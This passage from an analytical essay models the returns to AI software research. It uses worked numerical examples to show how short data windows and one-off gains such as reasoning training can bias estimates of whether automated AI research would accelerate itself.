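An invented example shows how large the error can be. It uses the growth equation from the last section, with λ and β both at 1, so the true r is 1. The constant δ is 3, and software and research input both start at 1. Research input grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold, which is Tadepalli's figure for staff at leading laboratories. Then

dA/dt = 3 × R, with R = e^(0.86t)

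A = 1 + (3 / 0.86) × (e^(0.86t) − 1)

| Year | Research input at year end | Software at year end | Log growth of software | Ratio to input growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 43.5 | 0.94 | 1.1 |

Each unit of research adds three units of software every year, so researchers never produce less in absolute terms. In the first year, the stock of software starts at 1 and grows almost sixfold. In the third year, researchers add about 27 units, but the stock starts at 17, so it grows by a factor of only 2.6.

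An analyst with only the first year's data would estimate r at 2 and predict that fully automated research would speed itself up. With λ at 1, the analyst would expect each doubling of software to take 71% as long as the one before, but every doubling would actually take the same time.

### Why the ratio works only in steady growth

Rearranging the equation for how software growth changes over time gives the size of the error:

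g_A / g_R = r − (rate of change of ln g_A) / (β × g_R)

The last term is zero only when software grows at a constant rate. If growth is slowing, the term is negative, and subtracting it raises the ratio above r. In the first year of the example, software's growth rate falls from 3.00 to 1.23, so its logarithm falls by 0.89. The ratio is therefore 1 + 0.89 / 0.86, or 2.03.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the survey that supplied the estimate for computer chess, calls dividing the growth rates the "naive method". According to the survey, the method works best when growth is already exponential, but it also works well with noisy data if research input keeps rising and λ is large enough.

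A small λ makes the early error last longer. If λ and β are both 0.25, r is still 1, but the ratio is 2.8, 2.1 and 1.7 in the first three years and does not fall to an average of 1.1 until years nine to twelve. It is not clear from published work which case is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues use averages that put β at about 1, while Forethought's median assumptions imply a β of 0.25 and a λ of 0.6.

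But if software growth is speeding up because research input has begun to grow faster, the ratio is too low. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, so recent estimates of r might be too low.

That argument assumes δ stayed the same, but a new training method may have raised it by making every researcher more productive. This is what happens in the invented example. With δ at 0.86, software would have grown steadily at 0.86 a year from the start. Raising δ to 3 eventually makes software about 3.5 times as good as it would otherwise have been, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. For the first few years, a one-off gain like this looks like a high r.

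### One jump over two years or ten

The first reasoning models brought a gain that Ho and Berg put at roughly tenfold in pre-training compute. The logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the jump adds 1.15 a year to software growth if an analyst spreads it over two years, and 0.23 if the analyst spreads it over ten. Tadepalli's central figure for the growth of AI efficiency is 0.92 a year. With the jump added to it,

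estimated r = (0.92 + 2.30 / years in the window) / 0.86

| Window | r with a tenfold jump | r with a 3.2-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Five years | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Ten years | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Jump left out | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The smaller jump includes only the half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, that Ho and Berg attribute to training rather than longer thinking. It is the better figure for a laboratory with fixed hardware, because compute used for longer thinking can't also run more AI researchers.

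Even these figures probably count some of the gain twice, because half the weight in Tadepalli's 0.92 comes from data covering the years when the first reasoning models appeared. If the baseline uses only the older training measures (0.67 a year), r is 0.8 without the jump, 1.05 with a tenfold jump spread over ten years, and 2.1 with the same jump spread over two. The choice of window can therefore determine whether the estimate predicts acceleration.

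Tadepalli's simulations are just as sensitive to this input. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli also acknowledges that the ratio compares efficiency in one period with hiring in another.

### Errors that can lower the estimate

Effort on reasoning training may have grown far faster than total research staff, as laboratories moved people and compute into it. Suppose a field is growing steadily with a true r of 1, and its research input then begins to grow tenfold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Software takes time to respond, so its natural log rises by only 1.47 in the first year. Dividing this by the log growth of the field's own input, 2.30, gives an estimate of 0.64, which is too low, while dividing it by the log growth of total staff gives 1.7, which is too high. By the second year, the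 estimate based on the field's own input has recovered to 0.94.

The choice of staff measure affects the estimate even when effort does not shift between fields. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing the same 0.92 by that growth rate would give an r of 4.4, compared with 0.8 if the input includes experimental compute.

Saturated benchmarks push the estimate down, because a test on which models already score 95% can show little further improvement. If software grows by 1.2 a year but the tests measure only three-quarters of that, the estimate falls from 1.4 to 1.05. Combining many tests and adding harder ones, as Epoch AI does for its index, reduces the problem.

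Secrecy can also hide progress. Tadepalli's inference data come from open models, which may lack the leading companies' best methods. A constant lag would not matter, because open models would still improve at the same rate as closed ones, but a growing lag would mean that the data understate how fast software is improving. Companies that keep methods secret also solve the same problems separately. If this duplication is increasing, total staff grows faster than useful effort, and the estimate of r is too low for one automated laboratory that shares all its results internally.

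Secrecy can also push the estimate up, when a count based on papers includes rediscovered methods, as it may with DAPO's.

### A windfall or normal progress

Analysts who agree on all these figures can still disagree about whether to include the jump in r. Some would exclude it because an automated laboratory on fixed hardware might not get another like it.

Laboratories can scale up a neglected input from almost nothing only once. Reasoning training also seems to have needed the strong base models that growing pre-training budgets had produced. Tadepalli gives other examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

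Forethought makes a downward adjustment of this kind. It argues that researchers kept finding easy gains because they could try algorithms at each new scale of hardware, where no one had yet searched for ideas. They would not have had this advantage on fixed hardware. To estimate the effect, Forethought compares how quickly efficiency in image recognition doubled on two measures: every 9 months on Epoch AI's, and every 16 months on an OpenAI measure that held performance fixed. It therefore multiplies r by 9/16, which lowers it from 3 to 1.7.

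The opposing view is that software progress has always depended on occasional large finds, such as the Transformer. If gains that grow with scale are excluded, the growth rate Tadepalli derives from Gundlach and colleagues' results is only 0.09 a year. Dividing that by 0.86 gives an r of about 0.1, far below every published central estimate. An analyst who excludes each large find as a special case would remove most of the history that r is supposed to summarize.

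The same results are awkward for both sides, however, because the large finds became more valuable as compute grew, and compute stops growing in a software-only explosion.

Another jump could happen even with fixed hardware. If a laboratory found a neglected input, it could raise that input from 1% to 10% of pre-training spending by cutting everything else by about 8%. Better algorithms can also produce stronger base models on the same chips, and another discarded idea may work on those models.

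Automated researchers might also reach the next large find sooner. If such finds come every ten years and research input grows at a log rate of 0.86 a year, input grows about 5,400-fold between finds. Automated researchers could expand their effort that much in far less than ten years. This is a good reason to include the jump in a long-run average of r, but it doesn't justify an r above that average, because r already measures progress per doubling of research input, however quickly the doublings come.

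The choice between the two positions therefore depends on what causes large finds. If research effort causes them, the ten-year average is the right one to use. If they come from reaching new hardware scales, they would stop when hardware stopped growing, and the estimate should leave out the jump. Stronger base models probably play a role, which suggests an estimate between the two, since laboratories can strengthen these models with either chips or algorithms. Neither position supports the value of 2.4 from the two-year window, which would hold only if a comparable jump occurred every two years.

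Forethought's calculation already makes some allowance for both views. It multiplies r by 1.45 for post-training improvements and then by 9/16 for fixed hardware, which lowers r by 18% overall.

### How long acceleration could last

Acceleration stops once r falls below 1. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. It places that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI system that can fully automate AI research. By this rule,

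orders of magnitude gained before progress slows = distance to the limit × (1 − 1/r)

Forethought also assumes that each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(0.3 × (1 − 1/r)). With the limit 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of its range, the treatment of the jump makes an enormous difference:

| Treatment of the tenfold jump | Starting r | Software gain before progress slows | Fastest pace, relative to the start |
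|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.07 | 5x | 1.02x |
| Averaged over ten years | 1.34 | 600x | 1.3x |
| Averaged over two years | 2.41 | 2.7 million x | More than 5x |

The acceleration after full automation would be too small to notice if the jump was a one-time gain. If such jumps are normal, software would improve several hundredfold before progress slowed, but the pace would rise by only about a third. These increases in pace are on top of any immediate speed-up when AI takes over the work, which Forethought estimates at 2 to 32 times.

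The three values don't account for a fixed supply of compute for experiments. If this constraint halves r, as in the last section's example with α at 0.5, only the two-year estimate stays above 1. The rule for how r declines is also a guess. Forethought itself notes that returns could worsen much earlier, or hold up until software is close to its limit.

A laboratory might make another large discovery during the automated phase. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for this kind of temporary change, noting that the strength of the feedback can vary, so progress can sustain its own acceleration for a while and then stop doing so. When λ equals β, even a sudden tenfold improvement has no lasting effect on the pace, because the laboratory has ten times as much AI labour but each further percentage gain takes ten times as much work. If r is well above 1, the same improvement brings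 a lasting increase in pace.

Reasoning training could also affect how long an acceleration lasts without changing r. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when laboratories could no longer shorten the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more, and suggest that laboratories might avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. Reinforcement learning could then prolong an acceleration even if it offered no more easy ideas.

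### Better estimates from short data

A longer window reduces the early error, and leaving out a field's first years reduces it further. In the invented example, the ratio is 1.15 over the first ten years but 1.01 over years four to ten. Reasoning training does not yet have a record that long. For now, an analyst can measure all software progress over a decade or more, which includes earlier discoveries and the quieter years between them. The research input figures have to cover the same years.

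Another improvement is to treat pre-training and reasoning training as separate stocks of ideas, each with its own research input. If P is the quality of pre-training, Q is the quality of reasoning training and their gains multiply, then

A = P × Q, so g_A = g_P + g_Q

When both inputs grow at the same rate and both stocks grow steadily, the total r is the sum of the two values. A lasting second stock with an r of 1 would therefore raise the total from 1 to 2. But if reasoning training levels off, its contribution falls to zero and the total returns to 1. The doubling of r in the last section is correct only if post-training can keep improving for as long as pre-training does. Forethought warns that returns to post-training may diminish steeply while the base model stays the same.

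Early data cannot reveal how soon that might happen. Ord gives the standard equation for growth that levels off, in which K is the plateau:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is 1% of K, the growth rate is still 99% of its initial value k, and at 10% of K it is 90%. Ordinary measurement error would hide such a small decline. An analyst should therefore keep both possibilities open, a lasting stock and a one-off gain, until the growth of reasoning training has clearly slowed or continued for many more years.

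Estimating each stock separately depends on figures that only the companies have. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standardized reports that include how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for the same breakdown, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories and the share of technical advances that AI produces. To help estimate each stock, companies would also have to report spending on pre-training and reasoning training separately, because a single total would hide any shift of effort from one to the other.

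Intervals should also be wider than the spread of published growth rates suggests, because nobody knows how often large finds occur. If they arrive at random, one find in ten years is compatible with a true average of 0.03 to 5.6 per decade, at 95% confidence. With tenfold gains and the same baseline, that range alone corresponds to an r between 1.08 and 2.6. Uncertainty about staff growth, efficiency and the compute for experiments adds to this. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have tested these growth models on economies growing by a few percent a year, so there is little evidence that they hold at the speeds of an intelligence explosion.
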